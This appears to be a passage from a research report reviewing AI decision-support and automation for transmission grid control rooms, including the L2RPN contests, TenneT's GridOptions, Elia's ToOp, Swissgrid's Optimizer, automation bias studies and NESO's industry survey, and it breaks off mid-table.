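In 2023, the second-placed agent ran the grid better than Artelys's agent but did worse on alerts, so the 2023 results show more clearly than the 2021 results that operating well and warning well are different skills. Artelys points out that a perfect agent would never send an alert, while a poor one should send many. A TSO therefore can't judge an agent by its number of alerts without also knowing how often the agent fails.

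### The operator in these contests is an equation

No one received the alarms or alerts in these contests. An alarm reduced the budget and could change the score, but it had no effect on the grid or the approaching blackout. A warning counted as valid if it came at the right time by the organisers' definition. There is no evidence that such a warning would have let an operator prevent a blackout.

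The budget is also a very simple model of attention, since it refills at the same rate on a quiet night and during a storm. The 35-minute ideal, the limit of three alarms and the refill of 1.5 a day are design choices, and the paper reports no measurements of operators to support them.

The scoring even omits part of the paper's own theory of trust. In that theory, a relevant warning strengthens the relationship between operator and agent, an irrelevant one weakens it, and a failure without warning seriously damages it. But the contest deducts 1 from the agent's attention budget for every alarm, relevant or not. An agent that had raised ten useless alarms would get the same attention for its eleventh if it had waited long enough, whereas a real operator might have stopped listening.

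*Learning to run a power network with trust* describes the contest as a realistic environment for evaluating "trust between humans and agents". The contest is better evidence of whether agents can predict their own failures than of whether people trust them. The paper cites an experiment that shows why people's reactions need separate study. Researchers at MIT had people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with a learned agent and with a rule-based one. The players strongly preferred the rule-based partner, although the teams' scores did not differ significantly.

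### A design study in TenneT's control room

Apart from a user study of the tool that TenneT already runs, the work closest to a control room is a design project, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026). Senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked during two sessions in TenneT's control room. Their decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecasts were. They have plenty of time but poor forecasts a day ahead, while in real time the problem is clear but there is little time to solve it.

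Koster and colleagues therefore designed a different way of working for each situation. They used the Joint Control Framework, which lays out each step on a timeline, marks it as perceiving, deciding or acting, and assigns it to the person or the software. The framework also places each step on one of six levels, from the physical equipment up to the operator's overall understanding of the situation.

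| | Real time | Later the same day | Day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Operator's part | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes, then picks a plan | Fixes one substation's layout, then asks for additions | Compares forecasts and chooses which to plan for |
| Software's part | Finds remedies quickly | Builds on the layout the operator fixed | Tests each forecast's remedies against the other forecast |
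| Result | One plan to carry out now | A set of plans to carry out in stages | Several possible plans, with no commitment yet |

In the real-time example, an element has failed and the operator gives the software less than five minutes to search for a layout that could also withstand a second failure. In the contests, a moderate overload trips a line after ten to fifteen minutes. A five-minute search would use a third to a half of that time, and the operator would still have to compare the results and give switching instructions by telephone. Real lines have their own protection settings, so the time available may differ.

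In the TenneT design, the operator takes part in the search from the beginning, whereas the agent in the 2021 contest worked alone and called for help when it was in trouble. The operator should therefore have a better idea of the situation when something goes wrong, but Koster and colleagues did not test this. Their paper ends with a prototype of the screen, and two sessions are enough to suggest a design but not to show that it improves decisions. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, the master's thesis behind the project, Koster (2025) also collected expert feedback on the final design. Such feedback can help improve the design, but it can't show whether operators would make fewer mistakes with it.

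### Feeding an operator's preferences back into the search

Operators know things about their grid that are missing from the software. They may distrust a certain switch, or know that a layout caused trouble last winter. In *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use this knowledge without writing it into the model as a rule.

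Their program first finds the cheapest way to run the grid. It then produces 100 alternatives that cost at most 5% more, using random weights to favour different switches each time. Someone ranks the alternatives, and the program compares the ten best with the whole set. For each switch $j$, it calculates

$$w_j = \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{all}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{top}}$$

where $\bar{z}_j$ is the share of layouts in which the switch is closed. Suppose a line is in service in 60% of all the alternatives but in 90% of the favourites. Its weight is then −0.3. The program minimises a weighted sum, so the negative weight makes it more likely to keep that line in service in the next 100 alternatives. The operator never has to explain why the favourites are better.

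In their experiments, Bannmüller and colleagues ranked solutions with six formulas instead of a human operator, using measures such as the total overload or the number of switches changed. On the 118-bus grid, feedback improved the alternatives for three of the six: total overload, a measure of overall line loading, and the use of particular switching actions. The last result is less impressive because its formula favored the switching actions in the cheapest solution, which the program had already found.

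The method did not help with the preference for changing as few switches as possible. This is a serious gap because Gardner and colleagues report that German TSOs mostly keep to a default layout. Bannmüller and colleagues suggest that the design is the cause, since the program looks for alternatives with different switch positions, while this preference favors layouts close to the original. If the first 100 alternatives include no good example, ranking them can't teach the program to find one.

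An operator could not rank 100 layouts during a shift. With ten alternatives and three favourites, the typical result was slightly worse and the best layouts no longer appeared, but the feedback still helped somewhat. All the tests used a single moment in time and the DC approximation, and they assumed perfectly consistent rankings. Two operators might disagree, or one operator might rank the same layouts differently at the end of a night shift, and the program would treat those differences as information about the grid.

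### What AI4REALNET has measured

AI4REALNET could supply the missing experiments. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and covers railways and air traffic as well as electricity. It studies three arrangements: people in full control with AI support, people and AI learning from each other, and AI in full control.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating AI systems. Some of the tests simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. Others have protocols for measuring people's workload, trust and user experience on the project's InteractiveAI platform. The report describes how to run these tests but gives no results from trials with operators.

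The TenneT design study is one of the project-funded results published in 2026. The project has also continued the competitions' work on warnings. The AINETUS platform that Bessa presented in February 2026 includes a tool that predicts when an agent will fail. Further releases were due in September 2026 and March 2027, so trials with operators may still follow.

CORDIS also reports that the project's soft-label agent outperformed agents trained with deep reinforcement learning, "ensuring explainability and safety". The experiments that Hassouna and colleagues published support the claim about performance. But the experiments measured survival and cost on simulated weeks, with no operator present, so they don't show whether anyone could understand the agent's choices.

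### Automation bias and losing track of the grid

Measuring trust has a drawback, because an operator can trust an agent too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it properly, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not report it. Operators can also lose situational awareness, which is their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The 2021 contest's organisers describe such operators as "out of the loop". When these operators suddenly have to take over, they don't know what the problem is or where it started.

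The contests offer no evidence on either danger, but experiments in other fields do. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

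In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system for a navigation task and then made it fail. People with lower situational awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness, which supports the idea behind the TenneT design. Neither experiment involved grid operators, whose training and experience may partly protect them.

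RTE's plan for an assistant, like the legal duties of human oversight, assumes that the operator will catch the agent's mistakes. The chance that a wrong action reaches the grid is then

$$P(\text{wrong action}) = P(\text{agent wrong}) \times P(\text{operator misses it} \mid \text{agent wrong})$$

If an agent gives wrong advice 5% of the time and an alert operator catches 90% of the mistakes, the operator carries out a wrong action in 0.5% of cases. If a better agent is wrong only 1% of the time, but the operator has come to rely on it and catches only half of its mistakes, the rate is still 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a large improvement in the agent could bring no gain in safety. A competition score reflects only the agent's errors, not how many of them an operator would catch.

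A TSO could measure the second factor in a training simulator by giving operators congestion problems with the agent's advice, making some of the advice wrong on purpose, and recording how often they noticed. Other operators would solve the same problems without advice. To tell reliably whether a new screen design raised the share of mistakes caught from 60% to 80%, the TSO would need about 80 wrong recommendations for each design. Twenty operators could cover that with four each, though the TSO would need somewhat more operators because one person's answers tend to be alike. The wrong advice would have to be rare, since operators who expect a mistake in every second case will check more carefully than on an ordinary shift.

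## Software already used in control rooms

A few European TSOs already run software that recommends or takes actions on the grid, and their experience is more direct evidence about deployment than competition scores are. TenneT's GridOptions recommends substation layouts for the following day. Swissgrid, the Swiss TSO, uses its Optimizer to order balancing energy automatically. Planners are testing ToOp, a layout optimiser from Elia Group, the parent of the Belgian TSO Elia and the German TSO 50Hertz. None of the three uses reinforcement learning, according to their owners' descriptions.

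| | GridOptions | ToOp | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which busbars to separate, hour by hour | Which busbars to separate and which lines to disconnect | How much balancing energy to order |
| Method | Exhaustive screening and shortest paths | Genetic search | Machine-learned forecast and cost optimisation |
| Looks ahead | The next day | The next day | Up to two hours |
| Who decides | Operator | Planner | Software |
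| Status | In use | Under evaluation (May 2026) | Automatic since May 2025 |

### How GridOptions plans a day

TenneT built GridOptions for a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks and the lines have little spare capacity. Each evening, operators check whether the grid will stay within its limits the next day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that operators can wait about an hour for advice at this stage. By comparison, agents in the 2020 contest had milliseconds to respond.

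The tool covers nine substations (de Jong and colleagues give eight). It can rearrange the equipment inside them and open busbar couplers, the switches that join a substation's busbars, but it cannot disconnect lines or redispatch power plants. It works in six steps:

1. List the permitted layouts. At most three couplers may be open, every busbar needs at least two lines or transformers, and no single outage may split the grid.
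2. Run a DC power flow for every layout in every hour, both with all elements in service and after each single outage.
3. Keep the layouts that stay within limits for the longest runs of hours, making sure that every hour has several to choose from.
4. Combine these layouts into plans for the whole day.
5. Group similar plans and pick 20 to 30 that differ in the substations they use.
6. Check those plans with an AC power flow, in the commercial program that operators already use, and display the results.

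Most competition agents looked only at present line loadings, but GridOptions considers the N-1 criterion from the start. TenneT can do this because it has an hour to work with, the area is small, and it uses a fast approximation.

The fourth step treats the day as a route-finding problem. Each point on the map is a layout at a particular hour, and each road leads to a layout in the next hour. In outline, the length of a route is

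$$\sum_t \left( w_1\, \rho^{\text{N-0}}_t + w_2\, \rho^{\text{N-1}}_t + w_3\, s_t + w_4\, c_t + w_5\, d_t \right)$$

where the two $\rho$ terms are the highest line loadings with and without outages, $s_t$ is 1 if the layout changes at hour $t$, $c_t$ is the number of open couplers, and $d_t$ is the amount of switching between one layout and the next. The weights $w$ set how much each aim counts. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes, then finds the best plan without trying them all.

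Suppose a day has three periods and there is one coupler, which starts out closed. The highest N-1 loadings are:

| | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupler closed | 80% | 99% | 82% |
| Coupler open | 90% | 85% | 83% |

If plans are scored only on these loadings and the number of changes, with a penalty of $c$ per change and lower scores being better, leaving the coupler closed scores 261. Opening it at midday and leaving it open scores $248 + c$, and closing it again in the evening scores $247 + 2c$. The best plan therefore has two changes if $c$ is below 1, one if it is between 1 and 13, and none if it is higher. TenneT doesn't have to choose $c$, because GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and lets the operator choose among the resulting plans.

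### What operators see each day

In the first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans and repeated only the last of the six steps, the AC check, with each day's forecasts. TenneT ran the search separately on historical days and meant to update the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

Viebahn and colleagues give two reasons. The full calculation took too long, and a new set of plans every day would have overwhelmed the operators, who must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it. Faster software could solve the first problem. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) describes a new TenneT platform that runs standard security calculations at least ten times faster. A learned policy could also speed up the tool, and Viebahn and colleagues list machine learning as an option. But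 neither would help operators understand new plans faster, so an agent that invents a good remedy for every situation may be less useful to them than its score suggests.

The plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, even with little switching. That would bring a line loaded at 120% down to 96–108%, so TenneT would still need redispatch on some days. In one example, changing two substations in the morning relieved congestion for several hours.

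These results come from TenneT and its partners, including Artelys, the consultancy that won the 2023 Paris region contest. Viebahn and colleagues also report a significant improvement over the plans that operators usually consider, but they don't show the comparison and leave the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article. They give no figures for how often operators carried out a plan or how much redispatch it saved. The 10–20% is therefore evidence only of what the plans can do in calculations.

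### What the eight operators thought of it

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator had a separate session in the control room.

| Measure | Mean score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
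| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

For the task score, each operator worked through 11 small tasks, and the researchers recorded whether they found the right action on the screen. Four operators needed no help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often. The operators can use the software, but the score doesn't measure whether it helps them choose better plans.

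The trust questionnaire dealt largely with AI decision support in general, so its score of 69 is not a rating of GridOptions' advice. The usability score is less representative than the other two because it comes from only three operators, two of whom the researchers chose for their excellent first-round results. A workload of zero suggests the tasks were easy, and the researchers note that a more stressful situation might give different results.

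The study's main gap is that the tool never gave the operators poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including poor advice in further tests. Until that is done, nobody knows how many of the tool's mistakes operators would catch, which partly determines whether a wrong action reaches the grid.

GridOptions is expected to limit over-reliance because it shows operators several plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This should help an operator notice a plan that is worse than the others. However, all the predicted loadings come from the same forecasts and grid model, so comparing the plans would not reveal an error in the forecasts or the model.

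In the recordings, operators also sometimes skipped the drawings that show which switches to operate, because they already knew them. This saves time while the list of plans is fixed, but the habit could become risky if an update changed one of the plans.

### Finding every good plan for one day

GridOptions may miss some good plans because it samples its weights at random. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that finds all the best ones. The team, which includes staff of TenneT and Artelys, tested it on one heavily congested day on the Dutch grid. They judged plans by their highest N-1 loading, number of open couplers, number of layout changes, and hours spent away from the normal layout, in which all couplers are closed.

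Each hour had between about 20,000 and 39,000 possible layouts, which makes roughly $10^{106}$ possible plans for the day. The algorithm avoids most of them by dividing the day into blocks of hours during which the layout stays the same. A day contains only 300 different blocks, so the program can work out the best layouts for each one in advance. It then has to check this many combinations:

$$(d+1) \sum_{l=0}^{L} \binom{23}{l} F_{l+3}$$

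Here $d$ is the maximum number of open couplers and $L$ is the maximum number of changes. The binomial term counts the ways to place $l$ changes among the 23 boundaries between hours. The Fibonacci number $F_{l+3}$ counts the ways to choose which blocks use the normal layout, with no two of them consecutive. With at most three open couplers and at most five changes, there are about 3.3 million combinations. The program finished in under three minutes once the power flows were ready.

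In the normal layout, the highest N-1 loading that day was 144%. The algorithm found a plan that kept it to about 80% with five changes and three open couplers. Plans with only one change also avoided every overload. All of these plans necessarily stayed out of the normal layout for the whole day, since its highest N-1 loading was at least 100% in every hour.

"One change" understates the work involved, because the count excludes the switching needed to reach the first layout at midnight and to return to normal afterwards, and a single change can involve several substations. TenneT also wants to minimise the number of busbar operations between layouts, but the algorithm would have to be redesigned to take this into account.

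Groeneveld and colleagues gave an evolutionary algorithm 30 minutes on the same problem, and none of its versions found a plan without overloads. The best version found 9 of the 83 optimal trade-offs. This is a warning about search methods that return plausible plans, because without the exact answer nobody would have known what was missing. It is unknown whether GridOptions misses as much, since Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare the two.

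They suggest training a neural network to imitate the exact algorithm, which would give learning a role similar to its role in de Jong and colleagues' hybrids. The results so far cover one day and assume the forecasts are correct. They also rely on DC power flow throughout, so some of the plans may fail an AC check.

### ToOp and the limits of DC power flow

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes ToOp, which also searches with DC and then checks the results with AC. On one of its two test cases, taken from real European grids, only 16.9% of the layouts that looked good in DC passed the AC check. About a quarter failed because they did not reduce the overload in AC or because they overloaded more lines. For many others, the AC calculation found no solution, which the researchers suspected was often due to voltage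 collapse. The rate for GridOptions' plans could be quite different, since ToOp also disconnects lines and was working on a heavily stressed grid.

ToOp has less time than GridOptions and a much larger area to cover. German planners have about 45 minutes to settle the layout by hand, and Belgian planners aim for less than 30. The software has to finish within 15 minutes to leave them time to review the proposals. On the larger of the two test grids, it can choose from 168,596 changes inside 67 substations and can disconnect 318 lines or transformers. Combining just three substation changes with two disconnections gives about $4 \times 10^{19}$ possibilities.

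The program uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to existing layouts, combines them and keeps the best results. It runs on a graphics processor and tested about 768,000 layouts in three minutes on the larger grid. Each layout competes only with others that need a similar amount of switching, so a simple remedy survives even if a complicated one scores better. For that grid, the score is

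$$-(O + 200\, n_0 + 50\, n_1)$$

where $O$ is the total overload in megawatts, taking the worst outage for each line, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of lines overloaded before and after an outage. The three-line grid scores −282 before the split and 0 after it, which is the best possible score. But ToOp would never propose that split, because it first removes every layout in which a single outage cuts something off.

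ToOp reduced the total overload from 1,269 to 160 MW on the larger grid and from 2,637 to 905 MW on the smaller one. Each result covers a single moment of one historical day. On the smaller grid, the best layout used two splits and two disconnections, but two disconnections alone reduced the overload to 918 MW. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler layout, since the 13 MW difference is hardly larger than a typical forecast error.

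On the larger grid, no single split or disconnection helped, but some combinations did. An agent that picks the best action one step at a time would probably have missed them. A search that tests several changes together found them without training, though a learned policy might have found them too.

Planners at two TSOs are evaluating ToOp. Westerbeck and colleagues have not yet reported how often the planners accept its proposals or how much redispatch it saves. ToOp does not check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability, so the planners may have to run further studies. Elia Group has published ToOp's engine as open-source software without the planners' interface. The programme of LF Energy's September 2026 summit included a session on combining ToOp with OpenRAO, an open-source optimiser for other remedies.

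### Swissgrid's automatic balancing

Swissgrid goes further by letting software act without human approval, but on a different problem. Generation and consumption never match their forecasts exactly, so a TSO pays power plants and other providers to make up the difference. Swissgrid can order slower reserves ahead of time, including manual reserve in 15-minute steps. It can also leave the difference to its automatic reserve, which responds within seconds but costs more on average. The difficulty is deciding how much slower energy to order before the size of the imbalance is clear.

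According to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), the Optimizer does this in two steps. A machine learning model trained on two years of data forecasts the imbalance, and an optimiser then looks for the cheapest mix of reserves. The learned model therefore only makes the forecast, and the choice of reserves comes from a conventional calculation.

The software started in May 2024 as a decision support tool, but operators hardly used it. Swissgrid says that using it took too much time and that staff were sceptical after decades of activating reserves themselves. The company brought in interns to help operate the tool in the control centre, and between January and May 2025 it turned the tool into an autopilot, so operators no longer had to act on each recommendation. TenneT, by contrast, won over its operators by offering a small number of familiar plans.

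The Optimizer now carries out 96% of activations. Swissgrid reports that the average forecast error fell from 81 to 51 MW and that projected annual costs fell from €256 million to €198 million. With better forecasts, the Optimizer can order more of the cheaper reserves in advance, which Swissgrid calls the "riskier, but economically optimal path". If it orders 200 MW and the shortage is only 150 MW, the automatic reserve has to take back the other 50. These counter-activations rose by about 10%, but use of the automatic reserve fell by 28% overall.

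The cost figure is a projection, and Swissgrid doesn't explain how it allowed for differences in weather or prices. Those differences can be large. In January 2026, Swissgrid changed the price that market participants pay for imbalances, and *Active Balancing Meeting* (Loser, 2026) reports that balancing costs then fell by up to 75% compared with the year before. A simple before-and-after comparison could easily attribute unrelated savings to the Optimizer, or miss savings that it did make.

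The new price also made the Optimizer's task harder because it rewards companies for helping to correct the national imbalance. They now react at the same time as the software, and together they can overshoot. The imbalance became smaller on average but changed direction about 20% more often. A model trained on two years of data from the old rules could not predict this. Swissgrid responded with automatic selection of the most accurate model, a model that adapts to recent data, and an optimiser that takes risk into account. Any learned component in a control room could face this problem, because a rule change may alter the behaviour it learned from.

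Swissgrid's public descriptions of the autopilot give no maximum order, no condition for switching it off, and no procedure for taking over from it. *Optimizer Autopilot* does state that manual reserve is used first, that automatic reserve is kept for critical situations, and that operators maintain an overview of the grid. Operators check the results regularly, and the preparations for 2026 included monitoring and alarms. Swissgrid considers the pilot a success and plans to build further automation on it.

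### Why balancing is easier to automate than switching

A balancing mistake is usually small and easy to correct. If the Optimizer orders 50 MW too much, the automatic reserve offsets the excess within minutes and Swissgrid pays a little more. Swissgrid's *Swiss control power markets* explains that reserves work in sequence, so that another is always available. A switching mistake has no such backup. It may cause no trouble for hours and then turn the loss of one line into a cascade of failures.

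The Optimizer's decision is also simpler. It chooses a few quantities, and a slightly wrong quantity gives a slightly worse result, whereas moving one line to another busbar can change flows across a whole region. Swissgrid can also compare every forecast with what happened, which gives it about 70,000 quarter-hours of results in two years.

Switching depends more on knowledge that is hard to put into software. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed layouts to operators at European TSOs and asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The reasons for not switching included voltage angles, the number of switching actions and coordination with neighbouring grids. Carrying out a layout also takes more work, because TenneT's operators give switching instructions by telephone and can't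 operate some switches remotely.

Balancing is still risky because the automatic reserve is limited. In the Optimizer section of the *Active Balancing Meeting* slides, project manager Katja Moehring gives an example in which market participants' positions worsened an imbalance and Swissgrid had to activate the whole reserve. At such a moment, little reserve would be left to correct a large forecasting error. The Optimizer's record is therefore good evidence that a TSO will automate a decision when a fast, independent system can correct the errors, but it does not transfer directly to switching lines and busbars.

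### Language-model assistants

Some researchers are using language models to help operators run existing software. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes an assistant that takes a question in plain language, passes the calculations to established solvers and explains the results. It consistently gave correct results with several language models in tests on standard grid models, but Argonne does not report any use in a control room. Using trusted solvers protects against invented numbers, but the assistant can still misunderstand a question and return a correct power flow for the wrong outage. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a more limited tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that helps operators interpret alarms and runs on local computers.

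### The search for reinforcement learning in live operation

There appears to be no public account of a reinforcement learning agent controlling a live transmission grid or routinely advising its operators. The closest examples are tests on real data and research projects with transmission system operators.

Several of these tools come from China's State Grid. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) presents an agent for automatic voltage control. It is unrelated to Argonne's assistant. Shi and Wang worked at GEIRI North America, whose team won the first L2RPN contest. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), also from the institute, describes agents that adjust generators and move load between substations to keep lines within their limits. The researchers tested them on real planning cases from Zhejiang province, aiming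 to save engineers work in preparing future operating scenarios.

In the United States, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assessed voltage control with staff of the grid operator ISO New England in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, and they call the method's real-world application "underexplored". In Germany, the *InnOpTEM* project worked with all four transmission system operators (TSOs) on four approaches to topology optimisation, one of which uses several reinforcement learning agents. Britain's system operator, NESO, writes that a handful of TSOs are in the early stages of using machine learning, a broader category than reinforcement learning, for topology.

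The European AINETUS platform is probably the closest to ready for use. It includes reinforcement learning agents for topology and redispatch, and LF Energy has accepted it as an open-source project. *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* (Jones, 2026) reported in June that the platform was available to users worldwide. Any TSO can now try these agents on its own grid model, but none has reported using them in daily operation.

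A TSO could be running a reinforcement learning agent in live use without saying so, since grid companies keep many details of their control rooms confidential. But Swissgrid, TenneT and Elia Group have all publicised their tools, and the first company to use such an agent would have at least as much reason to publicise it.

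## What grid companies say stands in the way

NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* gives the fullest account of why grid companies don't yet let reinforcement learning agents run transmission grids. NESO, Britain's system operator, published it in December 2025 after interviewing nine transmission system operators and six software vendors. The report covers all software that recommends changes to a grid's layout, and only a small part of it concerns reinforcement learning. North American regulators, laboratories and utilities have also described their worries, though mostly about AI in general rather than agents that switch lines.

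### Who carried out the NESO study

The project took five months and cost £300,000, according to its web page, also called *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025). The project lead came from the consultancy EY, which worked with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) on the literature review. Two academics from Imperial College London checked the final report. The team identified seven vendors and gained access to six. It also read public material on a wider group of TSOs and attended two industry events.

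Several of these parties have a stake in the findings. The vendors want customers, the consultancy could profit from the programme it recommends, and NESO is seeking funding for the next stage. The findings are somewhat more credible because they hardly flatter the vendors. A bigger problem is that NESO doesn't report how many interviewees named each obstacle, so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from eight TSOs or one.

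### What "in use at 13 TSOs" means

NESO counts 13 TSOs where topology software is partly developed and in operation. The count appears in the vendor section of its study and seems to be a tally of the vendors' customers. The summary places them in Europe, Asia and the USA, but a later page leaves out Asia.

The software has been available for less than three years. Its main use is in operations planning, where a support team usually runs the simulations and then advises the operators. NESO also writes that current products "remain confined to test environments or limited control room support", so the 13 TSOs do not all depend on the software in their control rooms.

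The largest technical gap is that no product handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale. Vendors have largely solved the thermal part by searching with DC power flow and checking the results with AC power flow, as GridOptions and ToOp do. NESO puts the DC approximation's usual error at 1–2%, but the error can reach about 25%, and the approximation is least reliable when the grid is under stress.

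Using AC throughout would take 18 times as long for a grid the size of Britain's, by a figure NESO cites. Vendors' tools need 2 to 15 minutes for very large networks with many constraints. If the same ratio applied there, a full AC search would take between 36 minutes and four and a half hours, which might be acceptable for planning the next day but would be useless during an overload.

### A tool with its own copy of the grid

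Control rooms already have an energy management system, which analyses the state of the grid, and a SCADA system, which collects measurements and sends commands to equipment. NESO found that topology tools are not integrated with either. Most vendors build a separate model of the network, so the quality of the tool's advice depends on how closely that model matches the real grid.

On the three-line grid, a tool that minimises the highest line loading might connect the 70 MW generator to line 2 alone, because this gives a predicted maximum of 80%. Suppose a crew has taken line 2 out of service for maintenance, but the tool's model still includes it. Following this advice would immediately disconnect the generator. An operator would probably notice the mismatch on three lines but might miss it on a network with thousands of switches. A better search algorithm wouldn't help, because the mistake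 is in the data.

Interfaces are another weakness. Vendors and TSOs have designed most of them for support teams rather than control room operators. The tools at the bottom of NESO's scale run from a text terminal and require specialist knowledge. The more visual tools let operators explore layouts, but often don't calculate the best layout for the whole grid.

These problems limit what a TSO can do with topology software, but they don't always prevent deployment. TenneT restricted GridOptions to a small area and a short list of plans that operators know, which let it put the software into use without solving the stability problem. A TSO that wanted software to control a whole national grid would have much more to solve.

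### The drawbacks of machine learning

NESO says that the machine learning methods it reviewed, which include reinforcement learning and graph neural networks, share general strengths and weaknesses. The weaknesses it lists are:

- a need for clean historical data and involved training
- fragility when the network changes
- lower accuracy on unfamiliar data
- vulnerability to disturbances in the data
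- difficulty with several objectives at once
- limited interpretability
- a continuing need for a human in the loop

Experiments on grid agents support some of these objections. De Jong and colleagues' ordinary neural network did much worse on outages it had not trained on, and Zetto and colleagues' tree search agent did much worse when its reward combined several goals. The need for historical data is a weaker objection to reinforcement learning, since an agent can train in a simulator, but a transmission system operator would still need an accurate grid model and realistic scenarios to build one.

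NESO's list of strengths includes speed after training and the ability to find novel strategies. In an appendix, NESO adds that deep reinforcement learning often surpasses traditional or expert approaches. "Often" is too strong, given how well untrained greedy agents did in the controlled comparisons.

NESO is also inconsistent about whether machine learning can overcome the slowness of AC calculations. It writes in its summary of the TSOs that reinforcement learning and graph neural networks have shown that it can, but in its gap analysis it calls for more work to determine whether deep learning has that potential. The second statement is safer, because a fast prediction of AC results still needs checking before anyone switches a line.

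NESO's implementation plan is cautious. The first version, due in March 2028, would use DC optimisation to relieve thermal congestion across Britain, with a dedicated team to support the control room. NESO recommends leaving deep learning and "sequential solvers" to a separate research branch. If sequential solvers are programs that plan a series of layouts over time, NESO has left the competitions' central problem to research and chosen something simpler for its first product.

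### Whether operators object to AI

NESO reports that control room operators are "not apprehensive" about AI if it helps them with their tasks, although people often assume they will resist it. NESO makes this claim in a single bullet point, gives no figures and doesn't say who answered the question. The interviews were with companies, so the answer may have come from managers or innovation staff rather than the people on shift.

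Whether a tool helps operators with their tasks matters more than their general attitude to it. TenneT's operators had a good experience with GridOptions, while Swissgrid's hardly used the Optimizer when it took up their time, though Swissgrid's staff were also sceptical of the tool.

Jeremy Renshaw of EPRI told Utility Dive, an American trade publication, that executives who were sceptical of AI five years ago now use it in innovative projects. EPRI also contributed to NESO's study, so his account is not fully independent of it. Approving a drone project is also not the same as agreeing to let software switch transmission lines.

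### North American statements about AI in general

American grid operators mostly present AI as help for their staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning systems that give operators real-time information and recommendations. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, is more guarded, writing in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's enormous potential "will not be fully realized overnight". Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) likewise describes machine learning as something that will one day be a trusted partner to grid operators.

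Regulators are more concerned. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the commission saw new risks to critical infrastructure. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, these include hallucinations, bias, lack of transparency, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

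The order's 60-day deadline for utilities passed in mid-November, but there appear to be no published findings yet. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year. These reports could eventually be better evidence than interviews, because companies have to answer and the commission will compare their procedures with accepted standards for governing AI.

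For now, the order shows more about the commission's concerns than about grid agents. Its definition of an AI system covers anything that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a demand forecast and an agent that opens circuit breakers both count. The known uses by New York utilities are much closer to the forecast: predicting outages, analysing drone images of vegetation and improving customer service. Some of the listed risks also apply to some systems more than others. An L2RPN agent that picks from a fixed list of actions can't invent a substation, as a language model might, but it can still pick the wrong action.

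### Reconstructing what the software did

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) reported that outputs nobody can audit were holding back wider use of AI by utilities. One expert said most utilities would not be able to reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done, and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, and it concerns AI in general.

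The best competition agents would do fairly well on this point if a TSO logged the state of the grid, the shortlist, the simulated results and the final choice. An engineer could then rerun the simulations and confirm that the agent chose the action with the lowest predicted loading. The log would not show why the network left another action off the list, but the engineer could simulate that action too and find out whether leaving it out was a mistake. An agent that carries out its network's first choice without simulating it would leave a much thinner record, which gives a TSO that cares about audits a second reason to prefer agents that simulate before they act.

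### Statements about software that acts

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that tests grid equipment, separates AI that informs people from AI that acts. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) rates possible uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how mature the technology is.

| Use of AI | Consequence of failure | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
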